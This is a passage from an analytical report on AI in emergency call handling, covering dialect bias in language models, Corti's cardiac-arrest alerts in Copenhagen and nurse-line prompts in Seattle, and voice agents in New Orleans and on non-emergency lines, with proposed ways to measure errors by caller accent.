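A model can also interpret a sentence correctly and still produce a biased description of the speaker. Sociolinguists study this kind of bias in people with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects or languages and rate the speakers' character. Hofmann and colleagues adapted the technique for language models in 2024. They gave models tweets in African American English and equivalents in standard English, and measured how likely the models were to describe the writer with particular adjectives.

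*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models linked the dialect to words such as "dirty" and "lazy", and that neither larger models nor training on human feedback solved the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) adds that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave positive descriptions when a prompt named African Americans, but negative ones when only the dialect hinted at race. A test that only asks a model about racial groups would therefore have missed the bias.

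Kondapally and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,019 pairs of tweets and three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, aggression and incoherence. The African American English versions again got worse ratings, and the difference grew when a model was given both versions side by side. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, they found that naming the dialect made the bias worse.

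The side-by-side result is a reason for caution about software that ranks waiting calls, since ranking involves comparison. But trait ratings are different from urgency levels, and a model might rate a caller as aggressive and still send an ambulance. All three models also date from 2024.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on real tweets and their standard English translations. The models tended to give standard English continuations a higher probability, even when the preceding text was in dialect. The strongest trigger was negative concord, the use of two negatives to express one, as in "ain't nobody". A model can have this preference without misunderstanding the dialect, since changing "Imma stay" to "I'm going to stay" loses no facts. It is more worrying that the models assigned different sentiment labels to the two versions of a tweet in 15%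 to 53% of pairs. Callers often use negatives to report symptoms, so an emergency centre should test sentences such as "he ain't got no pulse".

Training is probably one of the causes. Developers use reward models, which score possible answers, to steer a language model towards responses that people like. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English, and often scored texts in it lower than equivalent texts in standard English.

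### Medical and triage questions

Tests on medical cases give conflicting results. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell the cases from 1,000 medical exam questions in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices. One patient spoke about money and work, the other about family and tradition. Twelve open models answered 63.5% of questions correctly in the clinician's voice, but 54.6% and 53.1% in the patients' voices, on average 26% more errors.

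In one case the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," but most of the models chose a form of dementia that causes visual hallucinations. The retellings are not in a particular dialect, though, and they are more than twice as long as the clinical versions and often add details. The results show that the models did poorly on patients' narratives, but not which feature of them was responsible.

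Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, found that wording had almost no effect on diagnostic accuracy in much stronger models. The study rewrote 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital in six styles, including anxious, less educated and dialectal, in Chinese and English. For each of five leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, accuracy varied by less than three percentage points between styles. This is the best evidence that current models can handle anxious or dialectal wording without losing much accuracy.

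Xia's study is less reassuring about emergency calls. Its English "dialectal" cases used general colloquial and regional expressions, not African American English. Most of the conditions were common and typical, and Xia rejected any rewrite that departed from the agreed facts, which would tend to remove the ambiguous sentences that cause misunderstandings. Xia also scored diagnoses, not urgency. A second measure compared the models' answers by counting shared words or characters, so it could miss a small change such as a lost "not".

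The models also received each record complete, whereas in an emergency call the facts emerge through questions. Xia describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in which patients' communication style did change the advice that conversational software gave. One likely reason is that a patient's wording affects what the software asks next. If so, a caller's communication style is more likely to affect a voice agent than software that summarises a finished call.

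The evidence on urgency ratings concerns language rather than dialect. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), one model changed the triage level in 25.9% of cases when the record stated that the patient did not speak English or needed an interpreter. About two-thirds of these changes raised the urgency. When the record stated that the patient spoke English, the model changed the level in 19.0% of cases, mostly lowering the urgency. A fine-tuned model changed the level in only about 5% or 6% of cases with either statement. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that a commercial model's triage advice also changed with the language of the prompt when the clinical facts stayed the same.

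### From a correct transcript to a wrong urgency level

Suppose a caller says "My mama been passed out", with the stress on "been". In African American English, stressed "been" means a state began long ago and still continues, so the mother has been unconscious for a long time. Someone unfamiliar with this usage might think she fainted earlier and has come round. Ordinary spelling doesn't mark stress, so even a word-perfect transcript omits the clue.

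| Step | Invented example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | "My mama been passed out" (WER 0%) | Assumed here, although Martin and Tang measured frequent errors on habitual "be" |
| Wrong paraphrase | "Caller's mother fainted earlier" | Inferred from measured errors on ReDial's problems and changed sentiment labels on tweets |
| Wrong urgency level | "Not urgent, patient has recovered" | Inferred, as no test above compares urgency levels for the same emergency in both dialects |

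The step from paraphrase to urgency needs the weaker assumption, because triage software that receives only the paraphrase has no sign that the mother is still unconscious and would naturally assign a low urgency level. It is unknown how often a model would write the wrong paraphrase. Xia's results suggest that the best current models would often get it right, but Xia's checks would tend to exclude wording this ambiguous.

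Rewriting the caller's words in standard English before triage is not safe. Singh and colleagues found that having a model first summarize the patient's story in clinical terms halved the accuracy gap, but the summaries sometimes included plausible details the patient had not given. It is safer to ask the caller a clarifying question, such as "Is she awake now?", and to keep the original words next to any paraphrase.

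### What faulty text does to a reader's opinion

A call-taker who hears the stress on "been" may understand more than the transcript captures, but errors on the screen could still affect how the call-taker sees the caller. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) tested this with subtitles in *Lost in Transcription*. They took one-minute clips of four talks by Indian entrepreneurs and used AI voices to give each speaker either an American or an Indian accent. Each of 207 American viewers watched one clip with accurate subtitles and another with faulty ones. The faulty subtitles were real Google Meet output, with an average WER of 31%.

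Viewers rated the speakers about half a point lower on a five-point scale when the subtitles were faulty. The average fell from 3.98 to 3.48 for the Indian accent and from 3.88 to 3.43 for the American accent. Viewers found the speakers less clear and less knowledgeable, even though they could hear them well, and also rated the content of the talks lower.

Accent made no detectable difference to the size of the penalty for a faulty transcript. The test was fairly weak, because each viewer heard only one accent and the artificial American voices may not have sounded fully American. Even if the penalty is equal, speakers whose accents cause more errors would face it more often.

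The effect could plausibly run in the same direction in emergency calls, since a call-taker also listens and reads at the same time, but its size would probably differ. Call-takers have training, follow set questions and know that transcripts contain mistakes, while the viewers were judging strangers' talks and had nothing to decide. But a call-taker under time pressure may have less opportunity to notice that confusion in the transcript comes from the software, not the caller. Kadoma and colleagues didn't establish whom the viewers blamed for the errors, and they cite an earlier study of subtitles that found no effect on opinions of the speaker.

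They also did not measure whether a lower opinion changes what anyone does. In an emergency centre, the relevant outcomes would be whether the call-taker doubts an address, asks the caller to repeat it or chooses a lower urgency level. A centre could measure these in training by giving call-takers the same recorded call with either an accurate or a faulty transcript.

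## Corti's call-listening AI in Copenhagen and Seattle

Emergency services in Copenhagen and Seattle have used software from Corti, a Danish company, to listen to real calls and advise call-takers during them. In Copenhagen, it warned call-takers that a patient might be in cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping blood. In Seattle, it suggests which callers to transfer to a nurse instead of immediately sending an ambulance. Researchers tested the Copenhagen system in a randomised trial. Seattle has published much less about its system, even though a city official warned in 2019 of bias based on accents, disabilities and race.

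### What the Copenhagen software listened for

A person in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions immediately, but a call-taker can't tell the caller to start them before recognising the arrest. Call-takers miss about a quarter of cases, according to *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019).

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes the tested Corti software as working in two steps. A neural network turned the audio into text, and a second model predicted from the text whether the call concerned a cardiac arrest. The software gave no reasons for its predictions. In live use, it updated the estimated probability of cardiac arrest every second, based on the conversation so far, and could raise an alert once that probability passed a set threshold.

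Because the second step relied on text, a recognition error in an accented caller's "he's not breathing" could remove the most important clue. The call-taker's speech might partly compensate, since a call-taker who suspects a cardiac arrest will ask about breathing whatever the caller's accent. But the software would then be relying on a suspicion the call-taker already had.

Blomberg and colleagues retrieved the calls for every incident the Copenhagen centre responded to in 2014, 108,607 in all, and compared the software with the call-takers who had handled them. *Machine learning to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls* (2019), a news summary of the study, reports that the software found more cardiac arrests than the call-takers did but also raised more false alarms.

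| Measure | Call-takers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cardiac arrests recognised) | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Specificity (share of other calls correctly left alone) | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Positive predictive value (share of suspected arrests that were real) | 33.0% | 20.9% |
| Median time to recognition | 54 seconds | 44 seconds |

Because fewer than 1% of the calls concerned a cardiac arrest, even a small difference in specificity adds many false alarms for each extra arrest found. At these rates, in 1,000 calls with about eight arrests, the software would find seven and raise 27 false alarms, while the call-takers would find six and wrongly suspect an arrest in 12 other calls.

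### The randomised trial

A more accurate detector helps patients only if call-takers act on its alerts. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. From September 2018 to December 2019, the same software monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen. Whenever it detected a suspected cardiac arrest, a program randomly showed the alert to the call-taker or withheld it. The call-takers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board immediately.

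The main comparison covered 654 calls in which the patient really had suffered a cardiac arrest. Call-takers recognised 296 of 318 arrests when they saw the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 when they did not (90.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Recognition took about 1 minute 43 seconds on average in both groups. Call-takers started giving instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of the others, which was not a significant difference.

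The trial could have missed a real benefit from the alerts. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but call-takers in the comparison group recognised 90.5% of cardiac arrests, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. Recognition was so high partly because the trial included only calls that the software had flagged, which were probably the more obvious ones. Across all the calls the software processed, call-takers recognised 77.5% of cardiac arrests and the software 85.0%. By a rough calculation, the trial's result is compatible with anything from a 2-point fall in recognition to a 7-point rise. Each call-taker could also see alerts on some calls and not on others, so what they learned from the alerts may have improved performance in both groups.

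The timing is stronger evidence that call-takers paid little attention to the alerts. On average, they recognised the cardiac arrest 20 seconds after the system issued an alert they could see and 22 seconds after it issued one that was hidden from them.

One likely reason is that most alerts were wrong. In the group that saw them, 2,122 of 2,581 alerts (82%) were for calls without a confirmed cardiac arrest. Call-takers who have seen several false alerts in a row have good reason to trust their own judgement. Blomberg and colleagues think that call-takers needed more training with the software and that it should raise fewer false alerts. Even so, if call-takers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests across the two groups, with a fairly small rise of 2.7% in the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens.

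The trial's servers were also too small for the workload, so the software processed only about three-quarters of the 226,130 calls the centre received.

### No results by accent

The trial report compares the two groups by the patient's age and sex, the caller's sex and the caller's relationship to the patient, but gives no results by accent or first language. The abstract of the 2019 study gives only overall figures.

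An overall figure can hide a large difference between groups of callers. Suppose that one caller in ten has an accent that the software handles badly, and that its sensitivity is 66% for these callers and 86% for everyone else. Its overall sensitivity would be 84%, almost the same as the 2019 study found. The 66% and 86% are invented, and the real difference could be zero. The researchers could have checked, because trained evaluators reviewed the recorded calls and could have noted whether each caller had an accent.

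### How the software came to Seattle

Michael Sayre, the medical director of the Seattle Fire Department, co-authored both Copenhagen studies. His department takes the city's medical 911 calls and began working with Corti before the pandemic. The public learned from *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), published in The Seattle Times on 14 June, that Corti's AI was influencing live calls. The department had confirmed this in late May, two months after the newspaper began asking.

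In 2019 the department and Corti signed a data-sharing agreement. The agreement described an application that would analyse voices, listen for intonation, filter out background noise and improve by training on real 911 calls. Corti says it doesn't own the Seattle data and may not use it to train models for other customers.

In the same year, a city technology officer warned the department in a memo that experimenting with AI on medical calls would create risks to equity. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a later Seattle Times story, she knew of research showing that AI could worsen racial and gender bias, and worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that the memo also covered accents and disabilities. She recommended ways to reduce the risks, including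 a plan to share details with the public, but the department seems to have done very little in response.

The memo gave the department a warning a year before Koenecke and colleagues published their audit of speech recognisers. It was a prediction, and as far as published accounts show, it contained no test of Corti's software on Seattle callers.

At first the department used the AI only to check completed calls. Staff could review only a small share of them by hand, and Corti says reviewing one call takes 30 to 40 minutes. In November 2021, Business Wire's *Seattle Fire Department Launches Corti Triage* announced software for creating and managing the protocols that call-takers follow. Corti's chief executive has written that AI has given Seattle's dispatch system real-time support since 2019, but Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, says that AI came into live calls only later. The protocol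 software may explain this disagreement, because software can guide a call-taker through a list of questions without any AI listening to the answers.

### The nurse line and the live prompts

In 2022 the department began transferring some callers with minor problems to a nurse line that American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs from a call centre in Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange an online consultation, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. As Beekman explains in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, the department also changed AMR's contract that year so that ambulances ordered by the nurses no longer had to meet the city's time standards. The city stopped tracking how long those patients wait.

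Corti's live prompts started in Seattle in December 2023. The software now monitors every medical 911 call and sends the call-taker a message when it classifies a caller as suitable for the nurse line. Harold Scoggins, the fire chief, told the city council that a message can depend on the caller's words, pace and tone.

If that description is accurate, an accent could affect the prompts even when the transcript is perfect. People often speak a second language more slowly than their first, so a model trained mostly on one group of callers could misread the urgency in another group's voices. Neither Corti nor the department has explained how much weight the software gives to sound compared with words.

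A false prompt in Seattle is also more dangerous than a false alert in Copenhagen, because it encourages a call-taker to withhold an ambulance from somebody who needs one. The Copenhagen software could only add help, so a false alert would at worst send an unnecessary ambulance, and when the software missed a cardiac arrest, the call-taker decided as before.

Poor recognition could send callers with unfamiliar accents to the nurse line too often or too rarely. If the software misses the words "chest pain" in a call that also mentions a sore shoulder, the call may look suitable for a nurse. If it recognizes little of what a caller says, it may not send a prompt, which makes an ambulance more likely.

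### More diversions, but no published outcomes

In a 2024 news release from Corti, Sayre credited the company's technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department corrected the figure to 32% in May 2026. A Corti spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

Even the corrected figure doesn't show that the prompts caused the increase. The nurse line was less than two years old when the prompts began, so its use may have been growing anyway, and Seattle had no comparison group like the one in Copenhagen. The figure also doesn't show whether the additional callers were the right ones to transfer, since transferring callers at random would increase it too.

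The department pays Corti about $260,000 a year. It had hoped the prompts would make call-takers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened, but he described the system as validated and said the next step was to use it on more serious calls. The claim of validation is hard to accept on the published evidence. A validated triage tool should at least have a known rate of wrong diversions, and the department had no outcome measures to share in May 2026.

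At a council committee meeting in September, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program's effectiveness, but gave no details. They have not said whether the evaluation will compare callers by accent, disability or race.

### The defence that people decide

The fire department and Corti both answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes every decision. Lombard says call-takers have the final say and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti says it supports trained call-takers who follow the department's protocols. Scoggins repeated the point to the council in September, and Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed it. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Humans must be in the loop."

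The Copenhagen trial gives this defence some support, because call-takers there kept to their own judgement even when the software was right. But the department's own claims for the prompts weaken it. If the prompts caused the 32% increase, they changed what happened to many callers, even if call-takers had the final say. If they didn't, the main published evidence that the prompts have any effect no longer holds.

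A call-taker would probably also follow a nurse-line prompt more readily than a cardiac arrest alert. Following the prompt would free an ambulance in a busy system. And because the city doesn't track callers after the transfer, a call-taker may seldom learn that a diversion was a mistake. Copenhagen's call-takers had a better chance of learning that most alerts were false, since an ambulance crew would soon see the patient.

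Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, objects mainly to the secrecy. He argues that anyone wrongly diverted has a right to know how it happened, and that callers can't avoid the software because 911 is their only option in an emergency. His objection still applies even if a person makes the decision, because a caller who doesn't know about the prompt can't ask whether it influenced the call-taker.

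Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer who directs a technology law clinic at the same university, thinks the oversight is inadequate given the stakes, though he doesn't oppose using AI on 911 calls. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist there, says it isn't clear whether the system is good or bad, and that she has no idea how the department has accounted for research on AI bias by race, gender and class.

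Bender and Muldowney (2026) make the objection closest to the 2019 memo. Emily Bender, a computational linguist who lives in Seattle, has long used automatic transcription of emergency calls as her example of a nightmare scenario. In *In Seattle, 911 Uses "AI" to Process Your Calls*, she and Decca Muldowney argue that a system needs testing on every variety of speech among its likely callers, including regional and second-language accents and speech affected by age or disability. They add that speech software works best on calm speakers, but concede that steering calls to a nurse avoids one common problem, recognizing street names. They want the city to end the contract.

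Their case for testing is strong, and the audits of other recognisers support it. They overstate the evidence when they say the system is sure to affect people with stigmatised speech disproportionately. Those people probably get worse transcripts, but nobody has shown how often a worse transcript changes a prompt, or in which direction.

### What the city reviewed

Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires a public report and council approval for certain technologies. Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) defines these as technologies whose main purpose is to observe or analyse the behaviour of identifiable people in a way likely to raise concerns about matters such as civil liberties, racial equity or social justice. The city never assessed Corti's 911 software under this ordinance. The report, which covers April to June 2026, lists the fire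 department's drones as needing a new review but does not list Corti's software among the surveillance technologies.

The department could argue that the software's main purpose is medical. The ordinance also excludes technology that collects data people provide knowingly and voluntarily, and 911 callers choose to describe their symptoms. But they didn't know that software was analysing their voices, and Calo's point about the lack of an alternative makes it doubtful that they provided the data voluntarily. Hutson says he doesn't see how the system could escape a review. The city had already applied the ordinance to a related tool, the fire department's dispatch software, which recommends the type of unit to send. Garcia and Jones (2022) audited that software in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*.

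One criterion in a surveillance review is whether a technology has a disparate impact on disadvantaged groups. The city would therefore have had to publicly consider the question raised privately in the memo, though the review would not necessarily have measured errors by accent.

The department has been more open about a newer Corti product, an app it has been piloting since August 2026 to transcribe conversations between paramedics and patients. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) explains that paramedics tell patients about the app, that patients can refuse it, and that paramedics correct the transcript before a language model extracts information from it. The assessment warns that the transcription and the language model may create inaccurate records. However, it doesn't mention accent or dialect or cover the 911 prompts, so it doesn't examine the risk in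 the memo.

The Urbanist reports that city policy now requires employees to complete a racial equity assessment before using AI in a new way, though it was unclear how the rule would work in practice. The requirement is closer to what the technology officer wanted. Sayre's plan to extend the prompts to more serious calls looks like a new use, so it should require an assessment.

The September hearing was mostly about the nurse line. Committee chair Bob Kettle wants the city to track how long patients wait for nurse-ordered ambulances and to consider time limits. AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change made before the contract ends. The memo became public in early November, and experts then called on the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete.

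### A death that came before the prompts

Some accounts link Corti's AI to the death of Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree who called 911 in 2022. A call-taker transferred her to the nurse line, and she then waited more than ten hours for an ambulance despite calling back several times. She died without receiving care, according to her estate's lawsuit against the city and AMR. AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

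The live prompts began in December 2023, so they can't have influenced the decision to transfer her. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless says that the system contributed to at least one wrongful death lawsuit. Her case isn't evidence about the AI, but it does show how badly a diversion to the nurse line can end under waiting rules that remain in force.

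Nobody has documented a case in which Corti's software harmed a caller in Seattle because of their accent, disability or race. But such a case could easily have gone unnoticed, because callers didn't know about the prompts and the city doesn't follow up diverted patients.

### How to test the memo's warning

The most important error is the diversion of somebody who needed an ambulance. An evaluation should calculate its rate separately for each group of callers:

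wrong diversion rate = callers who needed an ambulance but went to the nurse line / all callers who needed an ambulance

Comparing these rates between groups would show whether some callers fare worse, but not whether the software is responsible, because call-takers may also misunderstand unfamiliar accents. To separate the two, Seattle could copy the Copenhagen design. For a random half of calls, the software would record its prompts without showing them. This shouldn't deprive anybody of care, since call-takers would decide as they did before December 2023. The effect of the prompts on each group would then be:

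effect of prompts = wrong diversion rate with prompts shown − wrong diversion rate with prompts hidden

Here is an invented result:

| Callers who needed an ambulance | Prompts hidden | Prompts shown | Effect of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local accent | 2.0% | 2.2% | +0.2 points |
| Other accent | 3.0% | 4.5% | +1.5 points |

In this example, callers with other accents are at a one-point disadvantage even without the software, and the prompts widen it by 1.3 points, which would confirm the memo's warning. The warning would be wrong for these callers if the prompts affected both groups equally or narrowed the gap.

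Such a trial would need roughly 5,300 calls in each of the four cells, all from people who needed an ambulance, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.3 points. For a small language group, this could take years. A quicker first step would be to compare the prompts themselves. The software already listens to every medical call, so if the department has kept the prompts, an evaluator could check how often the software recommended the nurse line for callers in each group who turned out to need an ambulance. Actors could also read the same scripted emergency in different accents to see whether the prompt changes, although acted calls would leave out most of the effects of real distress.

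The evaluation should group callers by how they sound, which hospital records don't reliably show. About half of the callers in the Copenhagen trial were relatives of the patient, so the patient's recorded race or first language may not match the caller's. Listeners who don't know the outcome could label each caller's accent, level of distress and any speech impairment. The evaluation should also count the opposite error, sending an ambulance to somebody who could safely have spoken to a nurse. Otherwise, software that simply sends fewer prompts for callers it can't understand would appear to serve them better.

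Determining who needed an ambulance requires data on medical outcomes. Seattle Innovation & Performance's *March 2026 Updates* (2026) describes software, built by the fire department and the University of Washington, that links 911 dispatch records to health records. This would provide some of the data, but a diverted patient who gives up waiting or dies at home may never appear in an ambulance or hospital record, so the evaluators would also need AMR's nurse line records and the county's death records.

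## AI voice agents and live translation in American 911 centres

Unlike Seattle's software, which advises a human call-taker, a voice agent talks to the caller itself. At the end of 2026, American 911 centres use voice agents mainly on non-emergency lines. These are ordinary phone numbers for noise complaints, towed cars and minor thefts, and 911 staff answer them too. On emergency lines, software mostly transcribes and translates while a person handles the call, but in New Orleans a voice agent asks some 911 callers one question.

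In spring 2024, fewer than a dozen localities in seven states were using or testing AI for calls, according to NCJA, an association of criminal justice agencies. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres now use, pilot or evaluate it, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals published in December 2026. The 42% is a generous measure of adoption because it includes centres that are only considering a product. Respondents thought that AI should start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human workers.

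### One question for callers near a crash

A car crash in New Orleans typically brings 20 or more calls to 911, its director, Karl Fasold, said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. Since autumn 2023, the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 centre, has used an agent from the company Carbyne to screen out some of the duplicates. OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) explains how it works:

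1. Somebody has already reported the crash, and responders know about it.
2. Every call-taker is busy when another 911 call comes in from within 200 metres of the crash.
3. The agent tells the caller that this is New Orleans 911 and asks whether the call is about the accident at that location.
4. If the caller answers anything other than "yes", in any language, the call returns to the 911 queue for a person.
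5. If the caller answers "yes", the agent explains that 911 knows about the accident. It asks callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line, and tells the others that they may hang up.

Fox News adds that the agent can't end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is. It returns callers it can't understand to the queue. OPCD trained it on local 911 recordings to help it recognise New Orleans accents and street names.

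AI has not replaced New Orleans' 911 call-takers, although many people read in August 2026 that it would. The headline of Tyler's *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), in the Shreveport Times, continued "instead of a human", but the article itself said that the AI would only direct emergency calls to a human dispatcher. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek were among the outlets that ran similar versions, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), and worried residents rang the mayor's office. The Shreveport Times changed the headline on 10 August and apologised soon afterwards, according to OPCD's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026).

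The corrected version of *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) still includes a warning that AI agents might fail to understand strong accents and dialects. That concern is reasonable, but the harm depends on what the system does after it misunderstands a caller.

### How a misheard answer could misroute a caller

| What the caller means | Answer the agent registers | Result |
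|---|---|---|
| Yes, it's about the known crash | "Yes" | The caller may hang up, and a call-taker is free sooner |
| Yes, it's about the known crash | "No" or unclear | A call-taker answers a duplicate report |
| No, it's about something else | "No" or unclear | The caller waits for a call-taker |
| No, it's about something else | "Yes" | The caller hears that 911 knows about the accident and may hang up |

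Only the last error is dangerous. Suppose a man collapses in a shop beside the crash, and the agent mistakes his wife's answer for "yes". She then hears that 911 already knows about the accident. OPCD describes the instruction to stay on the line as being for people who were in the crash or know more about it, so it doesn't apply to her. She would probably stay on the line anyway or call again, but if she understood little English, she might think that help was coming for her husband.

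A recogniser is unlikely to confuse a clear "no" with "yes", because the words sound different. Longer answers are riskier, because someone might say "yes, hello, I need an ambulance" and use "yes" only to start speaking. "Uh-huh" and "uh-uh" sound much more alike, and the clinical review described earlier found that recognisers usually got such sounds wrong. Most of those errors were omissions or distortions, which should lead the voice agent to transfer the caller to a person.

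The agent can also misroute a caller whose answer it recognised correctly. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 0.13 square kilometres, enough to include a second crash round the corner. A driver reporting the second crash who doesn't know the street names might say "yes" when asked about the first crash.

Telling "yes" from any other response is much easier than transcribing a call, so the word error rates in the accent audits don't predict how often the agent fails. The rule also protects callers with unfamiliar accents, since an agent that can't understand them should return them to the queue. They will often have to wait there, because the agent steps in only when every call-taker is busy, although Axios describes the transfer to a human as immediate.

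### Three months without a recorded error

OPCD told Fox News that it had reviewed every call the agent handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. This is the only published accuracy result for the tool, and it doesn't separate callers by accent, dialect or language.

A review that finds no errors is stronger evidence of accuracy when it covers more calls. If it finds none in n calls, the true error rate is probably below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Carbyne reports that the agent triaged more than 3,500 events in 90 days. If OPCD's review covered about that many calls, the overall error rate would probably be below 0.09%. But if only 100 of those calls came from people with a particular accent, the error rate for that group could be as high as 3%.

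It also matters what OPCD counted as an error. Fox News interprets the result as meaning that the agent handled the calls it was supposed to handle and left the others alone. A reviewer using that definition might not count a caller who said "yes" without understanding the question. OPCD keeps the recordings, so bilingual listeners could check a sample and calculate, for each group of callers:

false "yes" rate = callers treated as saying "yes" who did not mean it / all callers who did not mean "yes"

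OPCD says its compliance team still audits the tool and that it won't use the tool for other kinds of 911 call unless it can ensure the tool works properly.

### Agents on non-emergency lines

Fasold is more relaxed about using AI on 311, the city's non-emergency number. If it makes a mistake there, he told Axios, "it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience." Many other centres seem to agree. The start-up Aurelian supplies a voice agent for matters such as noise complaints and lost wallets to more than a dozen American cities, according to TechRadar's *AI is coming to 911 dispatch centers*. Washington State's Tri-Cities area began using Aurelian's technology in January 2026.

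GovTech's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls* describes a larger system, made by Hyper. It went live in March 2026 after a year of preparation and testing. The county gets up to 400,000 non-emergency calls a year, and callers often used to wait five to ten minutes. The agent finds out what each caller wants and can move some callers up the queue.

More centres joined in the second half of the year. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports a phased rollout at Westcomm Regional Dispatch, with support for several languages. In Lake County, Indiana, an agent named AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. Salt Lake County's dispatch centre scheduled its agent, which supports 30 languages, to start on 4 December.

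Fasold's distinction works only if people with emergencies ring the emergency number, but some ring the non-emergency line instead. In the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*, the head of Aurelian describes a power cut during which about 600 people rang one centre's non-emergency line within two hours. One of them needed help because of a lifesaving medical device.

An agent on a non-emergency line has a harder task than the New Orleans agent, which keeps a caller only if it recognises one particular word. The non-emergency agent has to detect an emergency in whatever the caller says, and if it mishears the crucial words, it may carry on with its routine questions. Sending unclear speech to a person would help, but wouldn't catch an error like "now breathing" for "not breathing", which produces a clear sentence.

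Ivan Whitaker, who runs the Salt Lake centre, says in KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* that the centre's agent is "set very sensitive" to any sign of an emergency. This is sensible, since an unnecessary transfer does little harm. But the centre gets about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year. If one in a thousand were really an emergency, an agent that missed 2% of those would miss 12 a year. Both rates are invented, but they show why a small difference in error rates between accents could matter.

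Arlington County, Virginia, uses a simpler system built on Amazon software. According to Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, the system first tells callers with an emergency to hang up and dial 911. It then asks why they are calling and compares the answer with phrases the county collected from callers over about 30 days. If the answer matches a topic such as storm damage, the system asks the caller to confirm it. Callers who say "no" go to a call-taker, while those who say "yes" can accept a text message with a link, after which the system ends the call. A wrong "yes" is therefore harder to correct than in New Orleans, where the caller can always stay on the line.

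### Fewer calls for staff, but no count of errors

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, has collected the best-known figures on the benefits. Its *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025) reports that AI reduced non-emergency calls by up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado and by 36% on average in Monterey County, California. The 40% was Jeffcom's initial reduction compared with the year before, which later settled at 33%, according to NTIA's full paper.

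These are large savings for centres that can't fill their vacancies. They can also shorten the queue for emergency callers, which helps people with unfamiliar accents as much as anyone else. In San Diego, a dispatcher taking a call about a broken mailbox has to put that caller on hold when a 911 call comes in. Carbyne says its tool in New Orleans got distressed callers an answer up to 40 seconds faster on average.

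NTIA's evidence comes from a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders, and its figures measure workload rather than whether calls were handled correctly. In Monterey, the AI received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 (30%) without a call-taker. Depending on how a centre counts, resolved calls could include those that people abandoned because the agent kept misunderstanding them. Poor recognition of an accent would then make the reduction in call-takers' workload look bigger.

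The AI may have caused only part of the fall in Arlington's administrative calls. The county handled 22,167 fewer of these calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, but it had also hired a contractor to take notifications of towed cars, which had accounted for more than 19,000 calls in 2022.

### Translation while the interpreter is on the way

On emergency calls, live translation is more common than voice agents. El Paso County in Texas was using AI to transcribe calls and translate for callers who don't speak English by August 2025, according to Route Fifty's *AI helps dispatch centers do more with less, El Paso official says* (2025). The district's director said this reduced confusion and errors, but gave no measurements.

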